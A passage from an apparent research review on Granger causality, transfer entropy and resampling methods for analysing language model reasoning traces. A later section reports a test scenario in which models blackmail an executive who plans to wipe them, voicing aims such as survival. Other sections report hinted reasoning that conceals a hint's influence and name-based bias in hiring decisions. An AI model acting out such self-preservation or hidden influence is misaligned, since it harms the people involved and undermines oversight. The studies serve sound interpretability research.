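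Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, a page in an online guide, proposes using layers in place of time. For a component $X$ in one layer and $Y$ in a later one, the method estimates how much information $X$ gives about $Y$ beyond that given by all other possible inputs to $Y$. It repeats the estimate on random subsamples and keeps only the links that appear consistently. The method applies to the model's own computation, but only within a forward pass.

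Other related work does not test for links between features. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded GPT-2-medium as it generated text and measured long-range correlations and synchronisation. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, argues on theoretical grounds that next-token prediction is a form of Granger prediction. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run Granger tests, transfer entropy or PCMCI on token-level features across generated reasoning traces.

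### Transformers as tools for other data

Several papers with similar-sounding titles use a transformer to find causes in some other system. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast numerical time series and measured how sensitive each forecast was to each earlier value. They prove that, under assumptions much like PCMCI's, $a_{t-\tau}$ is a direct cause of $b_t$ exactly when

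$$E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(b_t \mid \text{past})}{\partial a_{t-\tau}}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

In simulations, this approach recovered the true links about as well as existing methods or better, especially when relationships were nonlinear or changed over time. These links describe the system that generated the data, so they do not show which of the transformer's components produced the forecast.

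The same is true of *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics* (Lu, Tabassum and colleagues, 2023), which used a transformer's attention to recover connections between simulated neurons. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) estimates transfer entropy between people in an online discussion. A language model predicts one person's next post with and without access to another's recent posts, and the difference between the predictions measures the second person's influence on the first.

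*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) compares a trained model's predictions before and after an event to find causes in vehicle fault logs with 29,100 event types. The method's guarantees weaken as the model's probabilities diverge from the true ones. If a language model generated the sequence itself, its probabilities at the same sampling settings are the true ones, which removes this source of error. The method could therefore suit a model's own traces, although it would find links between generated tokens rather than between hidden states.

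### Choosing links for intervention

A predictive screen takes little compute and is best used to choose which links to test by experiment. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure without ambiguity. If testing one link takes 100 runs with an intervention and 100 without, testing the top 200 links would take 40,000 runs, compared with about four billion for all 20 million links.

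*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar two-step approach across layers. It grouped features that were active together in recordings, then removed each group and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. For most of the concepts and relations it examined, only a few groups had a significant effect. A researcher relying on the recordings alone would therefore have inferred many more causes than the experiment confirmed.

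The screen can also discard real causes, such as a feature that matters in only a few traces. An analyst can estimate how often this happens by intervening on a random sample of the links that the screen ranked low.

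## How predictive tests mislead

A predictive test can indicate links that do not exist and miss real ones. To learn how these errors arise, researchers need a system whose links they already know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the MOS 6502, a chip found in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped 3,510 of its transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games.

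### A chip with known wiring

Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience. For the Granger test, they averaged the switching of transistors within each of five regions, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. They used 100 one-millisecond trials for each game and 20 past values of each signal. When testing one region's influence on another, they controlled for the past of the remaining regions.

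Some of the links the test found were correct. The decoder, which turns instructions into control signals, does influence the status bits, which record facts about the latest result. The registers, which hold small numbers, also influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong the test reported a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Measurement noise can't explain these errors, because a simulation records everything exactly. Averaging over regions may explain some of them. Five regions are too few to give a reliable error rate.

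Interventions on the chip were easier to trust but still easy to misread. When Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on in turn, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game from starting, and 186 stopped only one game. Those 186 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that happened to matter for only one game, so it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

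### Common drivers

Suppose a model writes couplets with one of two rhyme sounds, equally often. Call the sound $R$. The model copies it to the hidden state at the newline with probability 0.95, and separately to the final word with probability 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) If the newline state represents sound 1, the chance that the final word has sound 1 is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 86\%$$

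If the newline state represents sound 2, the chance is $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14\%$. By this measure the newline state looks like a strong cause, and it carries about 0.42 bits of information about the word. But setting the state by hand doesn't affect the final word, because the model takes that word's sound directly from $R$. Real models can also hold a rhyme at the newline without using it. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) warns that common drivers can mislead Granger tests of brain signals in the same way.

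Adding $R$ to both regressions removes the false link only if the analyst has recorded $R$ accurately. Suppose the best available feature for the rhyme sound agrees with $R$ 90% of the time. Among couplets where that feature indicates sound 1, the newline state still appears to raise the chance of a matching final word from 36% to 90%. Autoencoder features also track their variables imperfectly, so controlling for them usually removes only part of a common driver's effect.

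A link that weakens as the analyst adds earlier variables probably comes at least partly from a common driver. The analyst can also run the model over text that someone else wrote, where the model's hidden states cannot have influenced the words. If a newline feature predicts the final word as well in human couplets as in the model's own, the prediction is not evidence of influence. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) lists LPCMCI, a relative of PCMCI, among the methods that relax the assumption that the data include all common causes. In the couplet example, the simplest test is to overwrite the newline state and see whether the word changes.

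### Joint causes

Two causes can also act together in a way that no single link describes. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, take two series of zeros and ones. Each value of $X$ is a coin flip, and $Y$ follows the rule

$$Y_{t+1} = X_t \oplus Y_t$$

where $\oplus$ means "exclusive or" (XOR): the result is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. $Y$'s past alone does not help predict its next value, but with $X$'s past added the prediction is perfect. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is therefore one bit, the most that a zero or one can carry. Starting from $X$ instead gives the opposite impression: $X$'s past alone is useless, and adding $Y$'s past supplies the whole bit. The bit comes from the combination, and transfer entropy credits it to $X$ alone.

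$X$ does influence $Y$ here, since flipping $X_t$ always flips $Y_{t+1}$. The mistake is only in how much of the information is attributed to $X$ alone. Their other example is a bigger problem for a test used to screen for causes. Two independent coin-flip series determine a third, $Z_{t+1} = X_t \oplus Y_t$. The transfer entropy to $Z$ is zero from both $X$ and $Y$, so a test of single links would discard both causes. Something similar could happen when a model answers questions such as "Is it false that Paris is in France?" The answer depends on whether the claim is true and whether the question is negated. If both vary evenly and independently, neither feature alone predicts a "yes".

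James and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: what both provide redundantly ($R$), what each provides uniquely ($U_1$ and $U_2$), and what only the combination provides, called synergy ($S$). Then

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = U_1 + S$$

Conditioning on the second source removes the redundant part but adds the synergy. If a link is near zero on its own but grows when the analyst conditions on another feature, this suggests joint causes. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses intrinsic transfer entropy, which leaves out the synergy. If intrinsic transfer entropy equals ordinary transfer entropy, there is no synergy between the two series.

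Finding joint causes takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs of possible sources for each target, even at a single delay. An ordinary linear Granger test misses the joint causes in both XOR examples. Each input has zero correlation with the result, and a linear regression detects no effect however many series it includes. An analyst who suspects a particular pair can add the product of the two features to the regression, or change the two features separately and together in an experiment.

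### Hidden states that the text determines

In a standard transformer, predictive tests on hidden states have a further problem that no amount of data can solve. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states, the hidden state at a position depends only on the text up to that position. Let $x_{\le t}$ be the text so far, $h$ any hidden state or feature computed from it, and $y$ anything that comes later, such as the next word. Once the text is known, nothing about $h$ is uncertain, so $h$ cannot reduce the uncertainty about $y$ any further:

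$$I(y \,;\, h \mid x_{\le t}) \;\le\; H(h \mid x_{\le t}) = 0$$

The transfer entropy from every hidden state is therefore zero when the analyst conditions on all the text. Because it is zero both for a model that stores a rhyme at the newline and uses it and for a model that ignores the newline, it can't distinguish the two. Overwriting the state at the newline can, since this would change the final word only in the model that uses the stored rhyme.

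The obvious response is to condition on less, such as the last 20 tokens or the target's own past. Let $c$ be whatever the analyst keeps. Since $h$ is a function of the text, it cannot predict $y$ better than the text does:

$$I(y \,;\, h \mid c) \;\le\; I(y \,;\, x_{\le t} \mid c)$$

The right-hand side contains no hidden states. It measures how well the omitted text predicts the later word, so any transfer entropy the test finds comes from text that the analyst left out. That text can act as a common driver of the hidden states and the later word. For example, if the rhyme word in the first line falls outside the 20 tokens, the newline state will again appear to shift the final word from 14% to 86%. An analyst can check for this by having a different model read the finished trace and recording its hidden states. If they predict the later words about as well as the original model's states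 do, the prediction does not depend on the states having helped produce the text.

Causal discovery methods normally rule out this situation by assuming faithfulness. Under Butler and colleagues' definition, faithfulness requires that two variables that are independent given a third are also separated by it in the causal graph. Hidden states violate this assumption because they are independent of the next word given the text, yet they lie on the path from the text to that word.

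The text can appear to lose its influence in the same way. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different texts lead to different hidden states, reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the main result concerns only the final hidden state at the last position, and sketches how to extend it to the model's output probabilities. Conditioning on that one hidden state therefore amounts to conditioning on the whole text, after which the text seems to transfer nothing. As in the XOR example, which variable appears to have influence depends on what the test holds fixed.

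A regression on limited data cannot extract everything that a text or a full hidden state contains, so the estimates are rarely exactly zero. A feature can seem to add information because it puts something already in the text into a form that a linear regression can use. A better regression would shrink the link even if the model being studied stayed the same.

Other deterministic systems cause similar trouble. Butler and colleagues give an example in which $X$ influences $Y$ but not the reverse:

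$$X_t = 3.9\,X_{t-1}(1 - X_{t-1}), \qquad Y_t = 3.7\,Y_{t-1}(1 - Y_{t-1} - 0.2\,X_{t-1})$$

Rearranging the second equation gives $X_{t-1}$ from two successive values of $Y$, so $Y$'s record contains $X$. They conclude that a Granger test would report a false link from $Y$ to $X$. That would happen only with an imperfect predictor, because $X$'s last value already determines its next one. With a perfect predictor, the test would find no link in either direction and so miss the real one from $X$ to $Y$, since $Y$'s past also contains everything that $X$ could add.

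Sampled tokens do not have this problem, because each one includes a fresh random draw. The only solution for hidden states is to overwrite them while keeping the text the same.

### Redundancy and self-repair

If two features carry the same plan, testing each one separately shows two strong links, but testing each while conditioning on the other shows none, because neither adds information beyond the other. Experiments can be just as confusing. Removing one feature may leave the final word unchanged because the model uses the other, even though removing both changes it. Language models also show self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for a removed one.

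Redundant features are often easy to spot because their activations are usually nearly identical. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, a later project on the same chip, Wang and Kording (2022) removed transistors with duplicate records before looking for links. An analyst can similarly group language model features that are almost always active together. In self-repair, other components become more active after one is removed than they are in an undisturbed run. Holding those components at their original values shows how much the removed one was contributing.

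A predictive test can also find a false link when a circuit behaves reliably. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss a small network of neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach. Kispersky and colleagues applied Granger causality to this network and found a significant link between two cells known not to communicate directly. In simulations, the test found the right connections when the network fired irregularly and a false one when it fired in its natural rhythm. The false connection fitted the pattern of activity, but other connections produced that pattern.

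Srinivasan and Stevens expect the problem to be worse in vertebrate brains, which have more redundancy. Generated text also has regular patterns, such as numbered lists, tables and repeated formats. A link that appears in such passages but not in ordinary prose may reflect only the format, so the analyst should test the two separately.

### Shifting statistics and differences between traces

Two features can also become correlated because both change during a trace. Casile, Faghih and Brown (2021), in *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations*, simulated 40 trials of two unconnected neurons whose firing rates both rose and fell around the same moment. An existing Granger method for spikes wrongly found that each neuron influenced the other, because it could not represent outside influences and so fitted the shared change using the neurons'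 past activity.

Their remedy gives each neuron a separate baseline for each part of a trial, and in a fuller version an overall level for each trial. The firing rate $\lambda$ of neuron $i$ at time $t$ in trial $p$ is then

$$\log \lambda_{i,p}(t) = \beta_{i,p} + \alpha_{i,c(t)} + (\text{effects of all neurons' past activity})$$

where $c(t)$ is the time window that contains $t$, $\alpha$ is the baseline for that window, and $\beta$ is the level for the trial. They compared the version with only the time windows to the older method on 100 randomly wired networks of four neurons. Both found about 94% of the real connections, but the older method also reported 26% of the absent ones, against 3.2% with the remedy. At a 5% threshold, no more than about 5% should have appeared.

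Hidden states change with position too. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measured their entropy in Llama 3.2-1B from the first token to the 1,024th. Entropy rose with position and then levelled off, at later positions in deeper layers. An analyst can therefore leave out the opening tokens and give each feature its own baseline for each stage of the reasoning. Because traces differ in length, stages such as planning, calculation and answer make better windows than token counts do.

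Butler and colleagues distinguish a stationary series from a stationary causal model. A random walk, which adds a random step to its last value each time, spreads out over time although its causal rule never changes. Conversely, features may look statistically steady while the rest of the network changes how one feature affects another. Separate baselines do not correct for this change, so each stage still needs its own test.

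Pooling traces creates false links even when each trace is steady. Suppose two features are independent within every trace, but each is active at 30% of tokens on hard questions and 10% on easy ones. If the pooled data has equal numbers of tokens from hard and easy questions, the second feature is active 25% of the time when the first was active one token earlier, and about 19% of the time otherwise. The first feature seems to promote the second, but both only depend on the question's difficulty. Such a link disappears when the analyst tests each trace separately or subtracts each feature's average over the trace before pooling.

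### Slow signals, noise and coarse steps

Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014), in *Granger causality revisited*, simulated two brain regions connected in only one direction. Granger causality found the correct direction when measurement noise was low and activity was stable. When slow fluctuations dominated, it became unreliable if it was calculated with the usual autoregressions. Measurement noise made it unreliable with or without autoregressions. Both conditions apply to language models, because some features last for hundreds of tokens and an autoencoder's errors act as measurement noise. If a link changes direction when the analyst retrains the autoencoder from a different random start, these errors are probably the cause.

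*Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* (Friston, 2011) shows how a coarse time step can make a direct link appear where none exists. In its example, three regions influence one another continuously, but the second has no direct connection to the first. After one full time step, the regression coefficient from the second region to the first is −0.044 instead of zero, because within that step the second region has influenced the third, which has influenced the first. With only two regions, the coefficient for an absent connection is always zero. An analyst who records one value per sentence can likewise mistake an indirect effect for a direct one.

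### Rare causes among many candidates

Corrections for multiple testing limit the number of links that arise by chance, but the share of reported links that are real also depends on how common real links are. Wang and Kording measured how common they are on the 6502 by perturbing each transistor with a unique record and noting which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of activity, about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, or one in 120.

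Suppose a test finds 80% of these links and wrongly reports 5% of the absent ones. It would report 240 real links and about 1,785 false ones, so only 12% of the reported links would be real. With the 26% false positive rate that Casile and colleagues found for the older method, fewer than 3% would be real. A significance threshold of 0.1% would raise the share to 87% if the test still found as many real links. But a stricter threshold mainly removes chance findings. A common driver can produce a link as strong as any real one, and more data only make that link more significant.

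### The dispute over Granger causality in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued over whether Granger estimates are reliable at all. Stokes's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, criticised a widely used version that splits the influence between two signals by frequency. Stokes and the neuroscientist Patrick Purdon published the criticism in 2017, objecting both to how researchers computed the measure and to what it means.

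The computational problem comes from fitting separate regressions with and without the source. Even when the full regression needs only a few past values of each signal, the smaller one generally needs infinitely many, because the target's distant past contains traces of the missing source. Using few past values biases the estimate, and using many makes it erratic. Stokes found false peaks in these estimates and even negative values, which should be impossible.

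Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, replied that earlier papers had already solved this problem. Their method fits only the full regression and derives the smaller one from it. On Stokes and Purdon's three-signal example, it gave no negative values and much less bias. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the simulation independently. Separate regressions gave strongly biased estimates with three past values and widely scattered ones with 20, while the single-regression method followed the true values closely. *Granger-Geweke causality* (2018) also found that proper estimation removed the problem. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accepted the solution but pointed out that many analysts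 still fitted separate regressions.

The disagreement about meaning remains. Stokes had shown that the measure does not depend on how the receiving signal behaves by itself. A small example shows why this matters. Let the source $a_t$ be pure noise with a variance of one, and let the target be

$$b_t = \varphi\, b_{t-1} + a_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise, also with a variance of one. Without the source, the error variance is 2, and with it the error variance is 1, so $F = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for any $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. But $\varphi$ determines how long an effect lasts. If an experimenter raises $a$ by one unit once, the later values of $b$ rise by a total of one unit when $\varphi = 0$, and by ten when $\varphi = 0.9$.

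Barnett and colleagues regard this independence as a known and harmless property of a measure of information flow, and say that researchers who want the physical mechanism should use other methods, such as dynamic causal modelling. Stokes and Purdon reply that in practice people will read "information flow" as mechanism. Barnett and colleagues are right about the definition, and the measure does what its designers intended. But Stokes and Purdon's objection holds for someone asking whether a model planned a word, because that person wants to know the mechanism and the size of its effect. Barnett and colleagues also list nonstationarity, nonlinearity, outside influences, noise and coarse sampling as remaining problems, and all of these occur in recordings from language models.

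### Calibration on known systems and shuffled traces

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on complex artificial systems with known workings before using them on a brain. The same precaution would suit anyone screening a language model's features. In a simple version, the analyst writes a program that generates artificial feature activations, as sparse as the real ones and in traces of similar length. The analyst plants some real links along with common drivers, duplicate features, XOR rules and gradual shifts, then runs the whole screening procedure and counts the errors for each kind of planted pattern. The counts show which problems the procedure can handle. Krumin and Shoham did this on a small scale by first checking their Granger method on two artificial spike trains with a known one-way influence.

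An artificial program leaves out whatever its designer did not think of, so the next step is to use a small language model in which the analyst can test every link by intervention. This takes fewer runs than testing each pair separately, because one intervention on a source shows its effect on every target. With 100 features, 100 runs for each intervention and 100 shared control runs, 10,100 runs would test all 9,900 ordered pairs. The analyst can then compare the screen's ranking with the measured effects. Wang and Kording also used the measured links on the 6502 to train a transformer to recognise causal pairs from recordings alone. It did better than Granger causality on transistors and time periods not seen in training. Whether such a method, or an error rate measured on a small model, carries over to a new system depends on how similar the two systems are.

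Shuffled traces provide a check on the real data, but the result depends on what the shuffling preserves. Shuffling the tokens within a trace destroys each feature's persistence, so ordinary slow changes can look like significant links. Pairing a source with the target from another trace of the same question avoids this, but it also preserves anything the question determines. In the rhyme example, if the user supplied the first line, both traces would have the same rhyme sound, so the false link would survive the pairing and the analyst would know to distrust it. If the model wrote the first line, the sound would vary between traces, and the pairing would reduce the apparent effect from 72 percentage points to zero, just as it would if the newline state really had caused the final word.

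## Changing the written steps and resampling

An experimenter can measure the effect of a written sentence by replacing it and letting the model continue generating from there. The text before that sentence is the same in every run, which rules out confounding. The experimenter doesn't need the model's weights, only a way to restart generation from a chosen point.

### The procedure and the importance score

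To measure the effect of a sentence $S_i$, the experimenter cuts the trace just before it and has the model write a replacement, $T_i$, and continue to a final answer. Each such continuation is a rollout, and 100 rollouts give a distribution of answers. Another 100 rollouts that start just after the original $S_i$ give a second distribution. The difference between the two distributions is the sentence's total effect.

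Many replacements merely restate the original, which would make it look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only replacements that differ in meaning. A small separate network turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median for pairs of originals and replacements. Let $A$ be the answer after the original sentence and $A'$ the answer after a replacement. The score is

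$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \;\|\; p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If 80% of answers are right after the original and 50% after the replacements, the score is 0.22. It has no sign, so it does not show whether the sentence helped or harmed. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the plain difference of 30 percentage points is easier to interpret.

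The filter for meaning is crude. Its threshold is a median, so half of all replacements count as different however similar their meaning. The vectors for "The answer is 19" and "The answer is 20" may also be nearly identical, and the filter would then discard the replacements that matter most.

### Sentences that redirect a solution

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They picked ten competition mathematics questions that the model answered correctly 25–75% of the time, so that a sentence could either raise or lower the success rate. For each question, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function, such as stating a plan, recalling a fact or calculating.

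Under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had higher importance scores than recalled facts and calculations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model, showed the same pattern. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, gives calculations the highest scores. Plans look unimportant under this method because a forced answer can't benefit from the work they would have led to. A calculation changes the forced answer at once, even if the model would have done it anyway.

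In one example, the model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, but the right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate falls steadily until the model suggests converting the number to decimal first, and then rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that sentence does not reveal its importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion. One of the five replacements that Bogdan and colleagues print, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", also led to the right answer. Because it states the same plan as the original sentence, the score needs a filter to exclude such replacements.

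The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. In a question about counting digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made each of five later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely.

They compared these results with two measures based on attention. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and self-checks, and little to calculations. Disabling the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%. Disabling 512 heads in the same layers, most of them not in the first set, lowered it to 37%.

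The other measure keeps the written text fixed, blocks all attention to one sentence, and records how much the predictions for each later sentence change. Because the later words cannot change, this captures only direct effects. In the binary-digits question, it linked the first sentence expressing doubt about "20 bits" to the sentence that reached 19 and to the eventual explanation that leading zeros caused the discrepancy.

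Across pairs of sentences, the blocking scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the resampling scores, rising to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. A sentence's receiver-head score had a correlation of 0.22 with its resampled effect on later sentences. The correlations were positive in 18 or 19 of the 20 traces, so the methods agree somewhat, but too weakly for one to replace another when studying a particular sentence. Some disagreement is expected because resampling measures total effects and adds sampling noise. The methods also disagree about self-checks, which attract attention but have little effect on the answer.

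### Ideas that return after removal

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to support causal claims because it is only one of many the model could have produced. For example, when a model judged job applications, 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection. But resampling showed that the sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

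Their main case is a test scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's emails. The agent learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is also having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and their reasoning may include statements such as "My primary goal is survival." Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

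By the ordinary importance score, all kinds of sentence mattered about equally. The score can mislead here because a model often writes a removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore look for the idea in the new continuation, cut the trace where it returns, and resample from there, repeating until it stays away. The number of times it comes back is the sentence's resilience. They then compute a stricter score using only rollouts from which the idea is absent throughout:

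$$\mathrm{importance{+}{+}}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \;\|\; p(A)\,\big]$$

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, returning about one to four times after removal. Their scores on the stricter measure were also negligible, at around 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences planning the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects. The stated wish to survive therefore seems to have been more a rationalisation than a cause of the decision.

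The stricter score has a weakness if an analyst computes it by discarding rollouts in which the idea returned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a blackmail plan is removed, the model considers ethics in half of its rollouts. The plan returns in 30% of those and in 90% of the others. When the plan does not return, the model still blackmails 5% of the time if it considered ethics and 40% if it did not. Discarding the rollouts in which the plan returned leaves mostly those that considered ethics, so the blackmail rate across the remaining rollouts is 9%. Replacing the plan each time it returns keeps the two groups equal in size and gives 22.5%, the average that the g-formula would give.

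Discarding rollouts would therefore exaggerate the plan's importance. Macar and colleagues' repeated cuts are closer to replacement, so their results should be less biased. Any remaining bias would be more likely to create an effect for self-preservation than to hide one, which makes their finding of almost no effect more credible.

### Edits that the model would not write

Researchers often insert sentences of their own instead of resampling. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They tried to discourage a model from blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or a pause. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models or from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many candidates at the chosen position and kept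 those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero, while some on-policy ones eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if the inserted sentence were absent after 24–28% of the off-policy sentences, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones. The content of the sentences may explain some of this difference. A sampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" refers to the specific plan before it, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could be inserted anywhere.

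The pattern did not hold for mathematics, where the model ignored only 9% of handwritten sentences but 32% of resampled ones, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on context. *Thought editing*, which aimed to change models' behaviour rather than explain it, also found that inserted text generally worked better than on-policy resampling, which tended to restate the same idea.

Models can also recover from an edit, which hides its effect on the answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine open models at five points in each trace. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated text, and sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Recovery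 could more than triple the length of the reasoning, and an experiment that records only the answer would miss this effect.

One apparently harmless edit, having another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, did lower accuracy. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and the original model then wrote less and made more mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, so their results probably overstate how well models recover on problems at the edge of their ability.

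### Hints that act through many sentences

Resampling can also show how something in the prompt affects an answer when the reasoning never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions where the model gave the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each, they selected a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

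They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Because the prompt no longer contains the hint, this isolates the hint's indirect effect through the copied text. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the trace was included, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait", a sign of backtracking, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

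Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. If they are right, someone checking a trace for deception may not find a single false statement. But the size of the rise is hard to interpret, because in any trace chosen for ending in answer B, longer openings will tend to lead to B more often, with or without a hint. Comparing hinted traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint contributed.

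They found similarly small influences when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job. The applications were identical except for names that suggested a different gender and ethnicity. For each version, they generated 500 traces, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. The largest effects were a few percentage points. For example, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 points, and "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7. Some kinds of sentence appeared more often for one group of applicants than for another, and this difference in frequency correlated weakly (0.25) with the sentences' effects, in the direction of the model's overall bias.

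### Forks at single tokens

Some changes in direction happen at a single token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-3.5, now an old model. At each position in an answer, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to detect sudden changes in the distribution of final answers.

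One question depended on identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly every continuation ended in "Mia Sara". Such forks appeared in 63% of answers when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43% on exam questions, 27% on school mathematics, and 0% on a simple coin-flipping puzzle. A few occurred at apparently trivial tokens, such as an opening bracket.

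With so few samples, noise can look like a fork. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models, with up to 1,000 samples per token. Much of the apparent variation between neighbouring tokens disappeared. The distribution of answers barely changed or drifted slowly over long stretches, but a few sharp forks between them remained even with more samples.

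*Token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from a newer reasoning model. On an anatomy question, the chance of a right answer rose from about 30% to 80% when the model wrote "anterior", a token with a probability of only 14%. The author picked the examples by hand, so they do not show how common such forks are. With 20 samples per token, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The rise is still believable because the success rate stayed high for the following tokens.

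### Sample size and cost

If each answer is right with probability $p$ and there are $n$ rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ near 50% and 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so only differences above about 14 points are significant at the 5% level. Even if no sentence had any effect, about seven in a trace of 144 sentences would appear significant. Lowering the standard error to 2 points takes 1,250 rollouts on each side. *Forking Fast* confirms that the noise shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples, as expected for independent draws.

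Keeping only the replacements that differ in meaning makes the estimates less precise. If 50 of 100 remain, the standard error is almost 9 points, and if ten remain, it is about 17. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than ten different replacements are unreliable. The problem is worst for calculations, because the preceding text often leaves little choice about what to write.

Noise also inflates the importance score, because a KL divergence can't be negative. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, the average score is about 0.01 even when the two underlying distributions are identical. The scores for statements about self-preservation, 0.001 to 0.003, are below this, so they are consistent with no effect.

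The rollouts that start just after one sentence can also serve as the rollouts without the next sentence, which halves the number of rollouts needed. But if one set happens to contain too many right answers, the sentence before it will look more helpful than it is, and the sentence after it more harmful. A rise in accuracy is therefore probably noise if it disappears at the next position, and probably real if it lasts for several sentences.

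A trace of 100 sentences, with 100 rollouts of 1,000 tokens from each, requires

$$100 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 10 \text{ million tokens}$$

Bogdan and colleagues collected longer traces. If an average rollout covers half the trace, resampling at every sentence would take about 30 million tokens per trace, and resampling at every token would take nearly 900 million. Macar and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

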